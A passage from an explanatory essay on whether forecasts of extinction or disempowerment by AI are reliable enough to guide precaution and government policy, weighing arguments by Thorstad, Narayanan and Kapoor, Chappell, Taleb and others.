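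The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. He calls the tendency to place increasing confidence in the risks that science is least able to examine "regression to the inscrutable". In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *David Thorstad*, the hosts suggested to him that this might be reasonable, because researchers have shown that dangers such as asteroids are small but cannot show the same for AI. Thorstad agreed that any large risk must come from the sources that nobody understands well. But he thought people should have become less worried about those sources too when the better understood dangers proved small.

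Whether he is right depends on how the dangers are connected. Suppose there are ten suspected dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of being real, and research then shows that nine are not real. The table gives the chance that the tenth is real under three invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the tenth danger is real |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of the ten is real | 100% |
| The ten have nothing to do with one another | 10% |
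| There is an even chance that the people who name such dangers are right one time in five, and an even chance that they are never right | 2.4% |

Thorstad rejects the assumption in the top row, since nobody has independent evidence that one of the listed dangers must be real. Garfinkel's reasoning fits the middle row, and Thorstad's fits the bottom row, where each false alarm is evidence about the people raising it. Asteroids and AI have little in common physically, so ruling out the danger from asteroids is almost no evidence about AI. A failed warning from the same people about another new technology is stronger evidence. Thorstad's example is Yudkowsky, who once feared that self-replicating nanobots would destroy humanity and wanted to build superintelligence to prevent it. He later warned that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

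Leah Pierson, one of the hosts, pointed out that people in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reason to try to do as much good as possible, had also worried about pandemics before Covid and about AI before most others did. Thorstad replied that they had warned specifically of existential catastrophes, which have not occurred. He is right that a smaller disaster does not confirm a forecast of extinction. But if only extinction can confirm such forecasts, they could never build up a record of success, so the lack of one is weak evidence against them.

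### Are the probabilities good enough for governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a danger may be real before anyone can prove it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to governments acting on probabilities that nobody can justify. They know of only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: past cases, a model, or personal judgement. Insurers can point to accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. Physicists can model asteroid strikes, where thousands of small impacts help to show how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop, so forecasts of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement.

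Those judgements differ widely. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero.

A good record at forecasting elections would not show whose estimates of unlikely events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below ε, here 1 per cent. This forecaster exaggerates some dangers ten-thousandfold, but so few of the events are that unlikely that the two forecasters' average scores differ by only about ε². Detecting this difference despite random variation takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. Under another common scoring rule, it takes on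 the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

By the same calculation, sceptics cannot use their records to prove that a one-in-a-million estimate is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor think the uncertainty should still count against restrictions on AI, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, and argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether good policies should also help if the danger is high. The objection is sound, because a claim about which policies increase the risk needs the kind of evidence they say is missing. They could still oppose restrictions because of their known drawbacks.

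Other writers disagree about the value of numerical probabilities. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting company Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful to policymakers. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty and doubts that anyone can soundly estimate the probability of doom.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less to gradual disempowerment. They think governments can use forecasts of AI's economic and social effects, such as changes in the labour market, because forecasters can build up a track record on these. Most of the forecasts about wages, taxes and government responsiveness are of this kind, although a forecast of permanent, worldwide disempowerment is not.

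### Precaution without a confirmed theory

People insure their houses without a theory that predicts a fire. In *x risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell gives the example of a nuclear power station. He trusts that any given reactor has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime, but he still wants it to have safety engineers. He does not know which way of estimating existential risk is best, so he divides his confidence among several. If *cᵢ* is his confidence in method *i* and *pᵢ* is the risk according to that method, the overall risk is

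*p* = Σ *cᵢpᵢ*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone is 90 per cent confident in a method that puts the risk at 0.01 per cent and 10 per cent confident in one that puts it at 10 per cent. The overall risk is about 1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the method they trust less. Chappell leans towards about 1 per cent for the total risk of existential catastrophe this century, though he says his numbers are basically made up. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell, 2025) concludes that showing that the frightening scenario is unlikely is not enough to show that the expected stakes are low.

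Thorstad sees a danger in the same arithmetic, because when people average widely scattered guesses about something very improbable, the high guesses determine the result. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls it a gambit to give a bold claim a "nontrivial" probability without new evidence for it. He is criticising the claim that existential risk is high now but will later fall to almost nothing and stay there, which many people use to argue that preventing extinction has enormous value. He compares this with an invented future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Anyone can think of countless such futures, and most must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all come true. Each further use of the gambit also makes an argument less probable. If an argument needs three independent claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true,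 the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for any particular probability, and that Thorstad could not simply assume his own starting probabilities were right. Another reader added that the carol scenario is far more specific than the one Thorstad wanted to discredit, and that nobody wants it, whereas people in every century will want to avoid extinction. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on reasons for taking one scenario more seriously than another. Precaution therefore requires an argument good enough to distinguish a danger from scenarios like the carol one, even if it does not require a confirmed theory.

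The precautionary principle in international law allows action against a threat before the science is settled. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the existential threat from AI could in theory fall under this principle, because scientists still disagree about the threat. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb (2014) defends a version under which anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of severe public harm must show that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict what people may do. Taleb would reserve the principle for extreme cases, in which the harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. Human extinction is such a case, but relative disempowerment would be one only if people could never recover their influence.

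The principle also needs some threshold of evidence, or it would apply to every danger anyone could imagine. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a problem with such thresholds in the debate over whether AI systems might suffer. There, the principle recommends precautions, provided they are not too burdensome, for any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. But if nobody can tell whether an AI meets that threshold, nobody can be confident about when to apply the principle. The same problem arises when estimates of extinction risk are unreliable.

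Precautions can also do harm. Barnett opposes a halt to AI development even though he has put the chance of doom at up to 20 per cent. He expects AI to reduce deaths and greatly improve the lives of people alive today, and he doubts that a pause would make AI much safer. Someone could accept his estimate of the risk but disagree about how many lives AI will save or how much weight to give people not yet born.

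How much evidence a government needs should therefore depend on what it plans to do. Measuring AI's share of national income, or how often governments adopt policies that most citizens favour, would cost little and would be useful even if gradual disempowerment never happened. Keeping a way to reverse the automation of courts and police would cost more, but a government might want that anyway in case the systems failed. A ban on replacing workers with AI would give up much of the technology's benefit, so a government would need much better evidence for the dependence claim before imposing one.
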